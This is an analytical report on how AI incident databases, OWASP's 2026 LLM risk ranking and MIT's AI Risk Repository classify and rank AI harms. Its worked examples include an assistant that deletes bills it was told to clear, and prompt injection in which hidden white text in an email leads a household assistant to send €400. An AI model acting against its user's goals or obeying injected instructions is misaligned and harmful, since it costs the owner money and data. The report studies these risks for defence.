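One kind of attack, putting stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, shows how the two sets of rules work.

| Event | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish a laboratory result | Issue | Hazard |
| Testers fool a car on the road, and nobody comes close to harm | Issue | Hazard |
| During the test, another driver swerves and avoids a collision | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
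| A car misses the altered sign and hits another car | Incident | Incident |
| The collision kills someone | Incident | Serious incident |

*Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* (Schneier, 2017) describes a 2017 finding by Ivan Evtimov and seven colleagues that stickers could make a recognition system mistake a stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. AIID holds an article about that kind of attack, IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017). McGregor and colleagues used it as an example of an issue rather than an incident, because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. Under the OECD's definition, the laboratory finding is a hazard, since a misread stop sign could plausibly cause a crash. The OECD's monitor would pick it up only if news outlets covered it.

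Later demonstrations came closer to ordinary driving. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) showed that multicoloured stickers on stop and speed limit signs could make self-driving vehicles detect commands that did not exist or miss real ones. A year earlier, a content creator in Arizona had made Waymo's robotaxis stop by wearing a stop sign T-shirt. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) notes that no harm followed, which makes the stunt a hazard by the OECD's definition. AIID would probably class it as an issue, because an unnecessary stop does not come close to hurting anyone unless someone is right behind the car.

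AIID and the OECD classify a near collision during a road test differently. AIID would count it as an incident if the other driver prevented the crash, but usually not if the test car's own emergency brake did. The OECD would call it a hazard either way. A researcher comparing the two databases' incident totals would therefore find a crash avoided by the other driver included only in AIID's.

Neither database requires an attacker for an event to count as an incident. In 2020 a Tesla mistook a Burger King logo for a stop sign and slowed down, harming no one, according to the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020). If the car behind had run into it, the collision could have counted as an incident in both databases, even though the restaurant had only put up its sign.

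### What editors cannot find out

After a real crash, an editor would need evidence that the car had misread the sign. The police might find the stickers, but the manufacturer would have the car's logs, and a newspaper might report only that the car was driving itself.

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2025), Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed AIID's more than 750 incidents and found this sort of uncertainty throughout. The most basic problem is establishing cause, because the but-for test depends on what would have happened without the AI system, which nobody can observe. Companies know more than outside editors, but their logs may be incomplete or lost, and customers may have modified the system. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some of the uncertainty would remain even if the law required companies to report.

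The extent of harm can be just as unclear. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many families fell into severe financial difficulty, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues could not tell exactly when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended. AIID lists the scandal as one incident, though an editor could reasonably treat each family as a separate case.

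Other harms appear only across a population. AIID includes a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. It is uncertain whether any individual viewer was harmed, but the effect on public debate could be serious.

Severity is hard to judge when the harm is intangible, such as a loss of privacy or dignity. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) developed a scheme for classifying harm in the records of the AI Incident Database (AIID). Although they repeatedly refined their definitions and examples, their annotators still disagreed, partly because of differences in culture and personal experience. In an early set of classifications on the AIID, 41 of 100 incidents had caused harm and 15 were near misses, while it was unclear or unknown whether the other 44 had caused harm.

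A second classification scheme, which covers the technical causes of failures, handles uncertainty better. Its annotators mark each fact as "known" or "potential" and give their reasons, so that others can later revise the confidence level. This kind of evidence grade is in one way finer than ATLAS's, because it applies to each fact instead of to a whole technique. But when Paeth and colleagues wrote, annotators had applied it to only 188 incidents, about a quarter of the database. AIID's basic records rely on words like "allegedly" to express uncertainty.

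### How strict should the threshold be?

There is a good argument for excluding events that caused no harm, since so much is uncertain even about those that did. AIID has few editors, and each new incident takes time to research and tag. A strict threshold also keeps the word "incident" meaningful. If failures in testing counted, the companies that tested most thoroughly and published the results would appear to have the worst records, and they might well publish less.

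The best argument on the other side comes from aviation, the AI Incident Database's own model. The database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that aviation authorities call an event an accident if it causes substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident if it substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, and it would be just as worth recording if an automatic extinguisher had put it out. By that reasoning, the robot that shuts itself down belongs in the records too. If it does so every week, something is wrong with it, and one day the shutdown may fail.

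AIID could not get much of that information by changing its definition. Airlines and authorities can supply flight data and expert investigations, but AIID depends on what becomes public, and a factory has little reason to announce that its robot switched itself off. McGregor and colleagues hoped that a lower category, the "issue", would make disclosure easier. If countries began to penalise companies for hiding incidents, a company could report a doubtful event as an issue without admitting that it was an incident, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties. The event could then be classified later.

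Information about demonstrations is already public, but some of it is lost in the way AIID stores it. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, so that researchers can study both. AIID also separates them, but its records of harm that may occur have too little structure to be of much use. Paeth and colleagues planned to align AIID's issues with the OECD's hazards. That would be awkward, because AIID counts near misses as incidents while the OECD counts them as hazards, and it could fill the issues with speeches.

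A better solution would be to keep the strict threshold for incidents and give issues a date, a description and tags for the systems involved. Editors could require each issue to report a specific finding about an identifiable system or type of system, which would admit the stop-sign research and exclude Musk's warning. A carmaker could then look up sign recognition and find both the 2017 paper and the 2025 road-sign tests, even if no related crash had occurred.

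## How does OWASP decide which LLM risks rank highest?

OWASP's 2026 ranking combines a vote among security practitioners, weighted at about three-quarters, with incident records, which make up the rest. Prompt injection had one of the widest gaps between the two. Practitioners voted it first, but on the records alone it would have missed the top ten. It stayed first in the combined ranking. OWASP explains its low rank in the records by saying that defenders fight it so hard that few successful attacks become public. That may be true, but testing it would require data on failed attacks.

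### Ranking by vote

The 2023 and 2025 lists relied on practitioners' judgment. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project behind the lists, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the first list came out. In October 2024, OWASP asked its newsletter readers to vote on the second edition, and it released the result a month later as the 2025 list.

There was little other evidence at that stage, and a vote can capture attacks that are missing from public records. Someone who defends a bank's chatbot knows about attacks that the bank never announced. But a vote held by newsletter reflects only the views of those who choose to answer, and people tend to name the dangers they already work on.

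In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a Chinese-language guide for developers, Eric (2026) wrote down the LLM risks he considered most important before he read the new OWASP list. He named prompt injection, excessive permissions and the disclosure of too much information, which matched four of OWASP's ten entries. He did not think of supply chain attacks, data poisoning, runaway consumption or misinformation. He had pictured a single request passing through a system, so he overlooked risks that enter when someone builds or updates a model, or that arise when a person believes a false answer. One developer's guesses are weak evidence of how hundreds of voters judge risks, but the voters also ranked misinformation near the bottom.

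Some of the people behind the list also have a commercial interest in the subject. Cyber Security News names Wilson and Rock Lambros as the project's leads, and OWASP's *Top 10 List for LLM & GenAI* lists Lambros as director of AI standards and governance at Zenity, the agent security company that worked with MITRE on ATLAS. In OWASP's announcement of the 2026 list, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said the high rank of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". These ties are a good reason to want a check that doesn't depend on the industry's opinion, though they are not evidence that anyone tilted the result.

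### The 2026 method

The project team built programs called classifiers to assign each of its 7,714 records of software flaws and AI harms to a type of risk. The classifiers placed 86% of the records, leaving 1,075 unassigned.

The team then compared the sorted records with the practitioners' vote and combined the two, giving the vote three-quarters of the weight. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders favoured the vote because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want a single noisy year of data to override practitioners' collective judgment. They considered the records' one-quarter weight enough to move an entry by a tier where the vote and the records differed widely.

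The table gives the resulting order beside the ranks from the 2025 list.

| Risk | 2026 rank | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 8 | 7 |
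| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 |

Eight of the ten entries changed rank. Unbounded consumption rose four places and excessive agency rose three, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a web security company, calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list.

The spread of agents probably contributed to both rises. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but by 2026 agents with memory, file access and permission to act had become the norm. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security explained that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, so an attacker, or an agent stuck in a loop, can exhaust a company's budget.

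Larry Maccherone of Lumenize objects to the high rank of excessive agency. He argues that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting that agency could leave the system less secure. But OWASP's category covers only agency beyond what the job requires, so it would exclude access needed for repairs. People may well disagree about how much access that is.

Changes in rank are a poor measure of how the dangers have changed. The 2025 ranks came from judgment alone, while the 2026 ranks came partly from records, so an entry could move even if the voters' views and the danger stayed the same. OWASP also redrew several categories. Prompt injection now includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video. Hidden context exposure used to cover only the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and now covers any background material that the user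 doesn't see. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened it.

### What the records measure

The records behind OWASP's research include flaws that attackers may never have exploited. OWASP (2026) therefore goes too far in describing the research as "grounded in thousands of real-world AI security incidents", as did Bargury in calling the records "real incident data".

The 7,714 "incidents" in OWASP's collection could include both published flaws that harmed no one and attacks that did harm. For example, a researcher might find that an email assistant's settings page lets strangers read its stored messages, and the developer might fix it before anyone loses anything. That flaw could be listed alongside a case in which a thief read the messages and blackmailed their owner.

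How much this matters depends on how many records came from each source. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives the shares, but the sizes of the harm databases allow a rough estimate. AIID's incident numbering had reached only 1,618 by the summer of 2026. If OWASP used AIID as its harm database and counted incidents rather than articles about them, AIID supplied at most 21% of the records and vulnerability databases at least 79%. AIID's real share would be smaller, because many of its incidents don't involve language models. If OWASP instead used the OECD's monitor, which has more than 19,000 entries, harms and warnings could make up most of the collection.

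*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a similar collection that is open to inspection, contains 7,725 entries, which it describes as "real-world and research incidents", and maps them to the OWASP categories. According to the documentation for *genai incidents*, the software that builds the collection, it combines incidents from the OECD's monitor with AI-related flaws from public vulnerability databases. Its total is close to OWASP's, but there is no evidence that OWASP used it. The collection labels each entry as curated, reviewed or automatic, so researchers can exclude those added by software alone. OWASP's records would be more useful with a similar label, and even more useful with one that showed whether each entry was a flaw, an exploited flaw or a case of harm.

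Without such labels, the count for a category may depend mainly on how its failures become known. Vulnerability databases suit faults that belong to a particular product and that its developer can fix, such as a program that runs whatever code a model produces. They suit prompt injection less well. Jason Soroko of Sectigo describes it as an architectural flaw, because a model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Parameterized queries solve the equivalent problem in traditional databases by sending commands separately from data, but language models have no similar safeguard. Because nearly every product shares this weakness and no update removes it, prompt injection may generate fewer entries than a series of small bugs that developers fix one at a time.

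The risks are also hard to classify. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 list that arranges the ten risks in rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, the middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre holds the final effects. Excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling are in the middle ring, though some can also be a way in.

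A single theft can therefore belong to several categories. When the email with hidden white text makes the household's assistant send €400 to a stranger, the attack begins with prompt injection, but it causes a loss because the assistant is free to make payments, which is excessive agency. A classifier limited to one category might choose excessive agency, because a news report would describe the payment in more detail than the hidden text. Prompt injection could then have a low count even if it were the first step in many recorded attacks.

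Cases in OWASP's separate round-up of exploits from 1 January to 11 April 2026 can fit the categories loosely. Claw Times reports that the round-up documents eight major incidents and maps each one to the LLM and agentic lists. One is the breach of Mexican government agencies in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits. The model was the attackers' tool and the damage was to the agencies' computers, so a company learns little from the case about how its own chatbot might fail.

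### Two disagreements

The incident records and the practitioner vote differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine confirms OWASP's statement that it would not make the top ten based on raw incidents. Misinformation was near the top of the records, but practitioners ranked it near the bottom.

OWASP takes the second result as a warning. Its earlier description of misinformation focused on people who trusted a fluent answer too much, but a false answer can now also trigger an action in another system. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code, invents a serious vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, so an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

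But that kind of waste would rarely reach a public database, so it can't explain much of the high count. Public failures are a more likely source. When a lawyer files a motion that cites an invented case, the other side has a strong reason to check the citation, and the court's response is often public. Misinformation can also occur without an attacker, so every answer a model gives is a chance for it to happen.

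Some of the count may even come from deliberate deception. A harm database contains many deepfakes and AI-written scams, in which a person uses a model to deceive others. OWASP's category is instead about models that produce false or misleading content which people or other systems then rely on. If the classifiers put deliberate fakes there too, the records would overstate how often models mislead people by mistake. Publishing the classifiers' labels for a sample of records would show whether this happened.

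The voters may well have ranked misinformation too low. Security teams traditionally look for intruders, but a company's own chatbot can give a false answer without one. The final list puts misinformation seventh, two places higher than in 2025.

### Why the weights don't explain first place

With a quarter of the weight on records, it is surprising that prompt injection kept first place. The simplest way to combine two rankings is to average the ranks:

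combined rank = 0.75 × vote rank + 0.25 × record rank

The risk with the lowest result ranks first. OWASP's statement puts prompt injection outside the top ten on the records, so this example assumes it was 12th. Invicti reports that the vote and the records fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second, so the example assumes it was second on both. Bargury said that they agreed "most clearly" on excessive agency, so the example assumes it was third on both.

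| Risk | Vote rank | Record rank | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 | 3.75 |

On these assumptions, prompt injection would finish third. It would finish no higher if it ranked 11th in the record, just outside the top ten, because its score would be 3.5. The vote would need more than 90% of the weight to keep prompt injection ahead of an entry ranked second in both the vote and the record.

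OWASP therefore can't have averaged ranks in this way, unless the two sources agreed on some lower rank for sensitive information disclosure. It may have averaged scores instead, which, unlike ranks, show how far apart two entries are. If prompt injection scored 90 out of 100 in the vote and 10 on the records, its total would be 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70. An entry that scored 65 on both would total 65 and finish second. Prompt injection stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit on the records. Here the lead is 25 points and the deficit is 55, a third of which is about 18.

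The other possibility is that the project leaders made an exception. ReversingLabs says the balance between vote and data determines every final rank, but Invicti calls the defence effect the main reason prompt injection stayed on top despite the gap. If the leaders used that argument to adjust the result, the 75/25 split does not fully describe the method, and first place depends on whether the argument is correct.

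OWASP could remove most of the doubt by publishing both rankings. Readers could then try other weights and see which positions change. An entry that stays near the top when the two rankings are weighted equally has much firmer support than one that ranks there only when the vote gets nine-tenths of the weight.

### Testing the defence effect

OWASP argues that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. If so, the public count understates the danger because it leaves out the attacks that defenders stopped.

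A count might also be low for other reasons. The number of public records depends on how many attacks people attempt, what share of them cause harm, and what share of the harmful ones become public. The table uses invented figures to show three very different situations that each produce 20 records.

| Situation | Attempts | Share that cause harm | Harmful attacks | Share that become public | Public records |
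|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Little interest from attackers | 200 | 50% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Poor detection | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 |

OWASP's explanation corresponds to the first row. In the third row, the public count also understates the danger, but there it does so because most successful attacks go unnoticed or unreported, which is much more worrying. Prompt injection could easily be in that position, since the household might never connect a missing €400 with white text in an email it has already deleted.

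The project's own experts give some reason to doubt that defences explain the whole gap. Wilson says injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them, and Soroko says no existing measure reduces the chance of success to zero. Invicti says injection through images, audio and video remains mostly undefended. The defence effect is still possible, because a team can prevent harm even when a model is fooled, as the household's bank does when it holds a payment for confirmation. But the effect should be weakest against the newest forms of injection, where a larger share of attempts should succeed.

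The defence effect, as OWASP uses it, is also hard to refute, because either a high or a low count would support ranking prompt injection first. The same reasoning could apply to other entries. Companies also work hard to prevent supply chain attacks, and programmers have long known to check a program's output before another program runs it. If defences lower the counts in those categories too, correcting only the count for prompt injection would distort the ranking.

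Better evidence would have to come from the logs of companies that run LLM applications. The most useful figure would be the number of attempted attacks per thousand systems in use, with researchers' tests counted separately. A high number would rule out the second row of the table, but it would not by itself show that defences were responsible, since many attempts are so crude that they would fail against any system.

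A company could test whether its defences explain the low public count by replaying blocked attempts against a copy of its system with the defences switched off. Suppose the maker of the household's assistant blocked 10,000 suspicious emails in a month, then sent them to an unprotected copy connected to a pretend bank account. If 3,000 led to payments, the defences had prevented a lot of harm, but if only five did, the defences would explain little of the low public count.

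The company would also need to examine a sample of the emails that its filter let through. The filter can count only the attacks it recognises, so a low count could mean that there were few attacks or that the filter missed many. If the sample contained many successful injections that nobody had reported, the third row would describe the situation best.

Comparing companies would also help. If the defence effect is real, poorly protected companies should suffer more harm than well-protected ones from a similar number of attempts. If they don't, OWASP's explanation is probably wrong.

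The evidence so far covers only part of this. The promotional prompts that Microsoft found show that companies do try to influence other people's assistants, which makes the second row less likely, but they don't show how many attempts the assistants resisted. For now, the defence effect is a good reason not to treat a low count as proof of safety, but it doesn't support ranking prompt injection first. Support for that ranking still comes from the vote and from Soroko's argument that the weakness exists wherever a model reads text from strangers.

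Risk managers distinguish *inherent risk*, the danger before anyone takes precautions, from *residual risk*, the danger that remains afterwards. OWASP keeps prompt injection first because defences hold it down, which means ranking it by inherent risk. That suits a developer starting a new product with no protection yet. A company that already has strong controls against injection may reduce its losses more by working on misinformation, even though misinformation ranks six places lower.

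### Scoring severity

OWASP ranks whole categories, but the flaws within a category can vary widely in severity. Invicti notes that OWASP rates hidden context exposure anywhere from informational to critical. A leaked instruction to be polite is harmless, but a leaked password could let an attacker take over a server.

OWASP is developing a separate tool, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), to score individual flaws. Version 0.8 appeared on 19 March 2026, according to AI Era's *OWASP*, a profile of the organisation. AIVSS extends version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the software industry's standard method, which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage could follow.

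The difference between a weakness's rank and its severity matters most for AI agents. Two assistants may be equally likely to follow instructions hidden in an email as white text, so both are vulnerable to prompt injection, which OWASP ranks first. The flaw is a nuisance in an assistant that can only draft replies for its owner to read, but it should get a much higher severity score in one that can pay bills without asking, because an attacker could empty the owner's bank account.

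A severity score doesn't depend on votes or counts of past incidents, so the defence effect cannot distort it. But it doesn't measure how often attackers will try to exploit a flaw. A team can use the Top 10 to decide which kinds of weakness to look for, and severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first.

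## Can a collection of published risks show which risks matter most?

OWASP ranks ten risks by importance, while the MIT AI Risk Repository lists 1,725 without ranking them. The number of entries under a heading shows only how often people who classify AI risks have named that kind of risk, not how dangerous it is. None of the five risks that experts rate as most severe makes up more than about 5% of the repository.

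MIT has also tried to set priorities by scoring the severity of recorded incidents and by surveying 272 experts. When people ask which risks matter most, the MIT AI Risk Initiative refers them to the survey rather than the repository. That is good advice, although the survey's top scores are too close together to rank the top risks with much confidence.

### How a risk gets into the repository

In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) looked for documents whose main purpose is to classify AI risks across more than one sector and place. Database searches, citations and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 candidates. Two reviewers screened 7,945 of these with the help of software that learned from their decisions, and they stopped when it no longer found relevant documents. The team kept 43 documents, of which 21 came from the searches, 13 from following citations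 and 9 from experts. By December 2025, further recommendations had added 31, for a total of 74. All but five date from after 2020, and 26 are preprints.

A team member then copied each named risk into the database in its original wording. A broad category, such as privacy risks, and a subcategory, such as leaking sensitive information, can be separate entries.

The team excluded documents about a single kind of risk, so a hundred careful studies of deceptive AI systems would add nothing to the count, while a report that mentions deception in a long list of risks would add an entry.

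### Coding one risk

The team adapted its causal scheme from a 2016 classification by Roman Yampolskiy and its subject scheme from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues. Many risks did not fit any of the 2022 taxonomy's six areas, so the team added a seventh domain for AI system safety, failures and limitations.

Suppose a framework warns that a household's assistant, told to leave no unpaid bill in the inbox, might delete the bills. A coder could classify the warning like this:

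| Question | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | The assistant takes the decision |
| Intent | Unintentional | The owner did not expect the result |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The household is already using the assistant |
| Domain | 7, AI system safety, failures and limitations | The system itself goes wrong |
| Subdomain | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | The assistant acts against its user's goals |

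Intent is the hardest of these to code. A risk is intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but the definition doesn't specify whose expectation counts. The owner did not expect to lose the bills, but the assistant set out to delete them. Coders follow the source's wording and do not infer intent, so the same behaviour could get the opposite code if a framework described the assistant as scheming.

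The subdomain can also depend on how the framework words the risk. If it described the assistant as misunderstanding the request, a coder might choose 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. Many risks fit several subdomains, but the coder has to pick the most relevant one.

One reviewer coded each risk, consulting the team where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check, in which a language model re-sorted an earlier version of the repository and chose the same domain as MIT for 83% of the risks. Many of the mismatches were defensible. For example, one entry covers the risk that AI-generated content can spread falsehoods, bias and private data, which MIT put under discrimination and toxicity and the model put under misinformation.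 Because reasonable coders can differ in this way, a difference of a point or two between categories means little.

### What the frameworks cover

Of the 1,725 risks, 1,480 had enough detail for the causal scheme and 1,506 for the subject scheme. The sources attribute 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, while the rest involve both or are unclear. Intentional and unintentional risks make up 35% each. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest cover both stages or have no clear timing.

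The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, or 33%, and the most complete covers 20, or 83%. In earlier versions, these figures were 34% and 70%. The 2025 update of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, preprint) listed the best coverage as 19 of 24, or 70%, but 19 of 24 is 79%.

A company that used an average framework as its checklist would miss two-thirds of the subdomains, so the repository is useful for catching risks the company might otherwise overlook. For example, only 7% of frameworks mention risks from interactions between AI systems, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

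### Why mentions are a poor guide

The table compares attention in the literature with recorded incidents. The first two columns of figures come from the 2025 preprint, which covered 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks. The last column uses counts from *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), which analysed MIT's classification of 1,498 incidents from AIID.

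| Domain | Share of risks | Frameworks that mention it | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% | 16% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% | 13% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% | 38% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 76% | 2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% | 21% |

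Malicious use makes up more than twice as large a share of incidents as it does of published risks. For socioeconomic and environmental harm, the share of incidents is about a tenth of the share of published risks. Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern in an earlier set of 869 incidents. They suggest that researchers neglect misuse because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour.

The incident figures don't rank the risks correctly either. A fake video that costs a company millions makes the news, but a gradual decline in job quality rarely produces a single event to report.

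The number of entries also depends on how finely authors divide their subject. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *December 2025 Update* (2025), nine frameworks added about 600 risk categories in April 2025, and another nine added about 200 that December. In a simple count of entries, the April frameworks would have about three times as much influence as the December ones.

Counting frameworks instead of entries would solve that problem, but frameworks borrow from one another. The 2022 taxonomy that MIT adapted is among the most cited in the collection, which also includes several similar taxonomies. If five frameworks copy a risk from a sixth, the repository contains six mentions of what may be one original judgement. Finding documents by following citations probably makes this worse, since it favours works that draw on the same sources.

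The repository also counts a speculative risk and a daily harm as one entry each. Among the frameworks added in December 2025, one drew on 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, and another analysed six possible catastrophes, including a sudden loss of control. The repository counts entries from both in the same way.

An entry shows who named a risk but not how well supported the risk is. Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture likelihood, severity or interactions between risks. They also list no field like ATLAS's maturity grade, so a reader has to open the cited document to find out whether a risk has ever materialised. Adding a field for the type of evidence the source relied on (an incident, an experiment or an argument) would help a great deal, and coders could fill it in while they had the document open.

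### Scoring the severity of incidents

MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies the repository's categories to AIID's records and adds severity ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains the original method. A language model first summarises an incident's reports, identifies the harms and assigns the causal and domain codes. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm using only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors.

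The tool originally rated ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative now lists 13. In the data that Giudici and colleagues used, each kind has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description.

The scale runs from 1, negligible, to 5, catastrophic. MIT's expert survey used an adapted version with these thresholds:

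| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4, severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

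By these thresholds, the theft of €400 from a household is negligible and the $25 million Arup fraud is substantial. The rating also depends on how editors group events, since they could record a thousand such thefts as a thousand negligible incidents or as one minor incident with a loss of €400,000.

Most ratings are low. For direct financial loss, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1, and ten have a rating of 5. Those ten are worth checking by hand. The survey team raised the minimum for a catastrophic loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. The tracker may still use the lower figure, but even then, ten incidents with direct losses that large would be surprising.

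It is unclear how far to trust the ratings in general. Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and that this happened more often with harms that are hard to quantify. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since said that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but its *How is AI harming us?* says a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

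Simple agreement rates can also flatter a tool when most incidents get the same rating. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each judge 78% of losses to be negligible, roughly the tracker's share for direct financial loss. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree about 66% of the time on whether a loss was negligible. If they actually agreed 80% of the time, kappa would be only about 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

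*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports kappas for a different tool, which uses a language model to match incidents to questions about particular harms. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.56 between pairs of humans and 0.69 between the model and a human. For harms from chatbots, the figures were 0.68 and 0.81. This rough check, with no more than six pairs of human raters per topic, suggests that software can match people at this kind of work. But people often disagree, so agreeing with an expert as well as another expert does is a modest standard.

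Even accurate ratings can lead to odd priorities. Giudici and colleagues calculated how unevenly each kind of harm is spread across the five severity levels, using a multidimensional version of the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. Environmental harm came first, with 0.4612 on one of their main measures. They warn that a high index does not mean greater severity, but suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination when people set priorities. Their formula gives 0.4619 when every incident has the same rating, and environmental harm comes close to that because nearly every incident has the lowest positive rating for it. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident rates above negligible for direct environmental damage.

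### Asking experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. It included 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels to show how much harm they expected over the next five years. They did this for a future with no additional measures against AI risks and again for one with practical, cost-effective measures. The mean severity of a risk is

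1 × *p*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *p*<sub>2</sub> + 3 × *p*<sub>3</sub> + 4 × *p*<sub>4</sub> + 5 × *p*<sub>5</sub>

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability of negligible harm and *p*<sub>5</sub> the probability of catastrophe. The table shows the five highest means without additional measures, beside each risk's share of the repository in the 2025 preprint.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe | Share of repository |
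|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 1% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 4% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 3% |

Competitive dynamics, in which AI developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems, is among the least mentioned risks in the repository but ties for the highest severity. The most mentioned subdomains, lack of capability or robustness (9%) and toxic content (8%), are not among the five most severe.

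The order within the top five is not reliable. Only 0.05 points separate first from fifth, and the uncertainty ranges for the chance of catastrophe overlap. Different experts also rated different risks (34 claimed expertise in environmental harm and 163 in lack of transparency), so an unusually pessimistic group could raise its own subject's rank.

When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% named weapons and cyberattacks, more than named any other risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but 20th by severity.

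The probabilities are probably too high. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and no risk fell below 5% even with additional measures. People who divide points among boxes tend to put something in each, which inflates the estimates for extreme outcomes. An expert who split the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, close to the highest figure in the table. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give such outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers.

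The word "catastrophe" also covers events as different as a $100 billion loss, a million deaths and a global collapse of democracy. Two experts could give the same figure while imagining different disasters.

The ranking also does not represent a consensus. Saeri and colleagues counted experts as agreeing on who is vulnerable to each risk and who should deal with it only if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. They did not apply this kind of test to severity, because each answer was a spread of probabilities, and they found that experts differed sharply over the chance of catastrophe. The survey is still a better guide to priorities than the number of times a risk is mentioned, because the experts at least assessed harm. But it gives stronger support for a rough group of serious risks than for any ranking within that group.

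### Where misalignment falls

Misaligned behaviour (subdomain 7.1) was one of the more frequently mentioned subdomains in the 2025 preprint, accounting for 7% of risks and appearing in 48% of frameworks.

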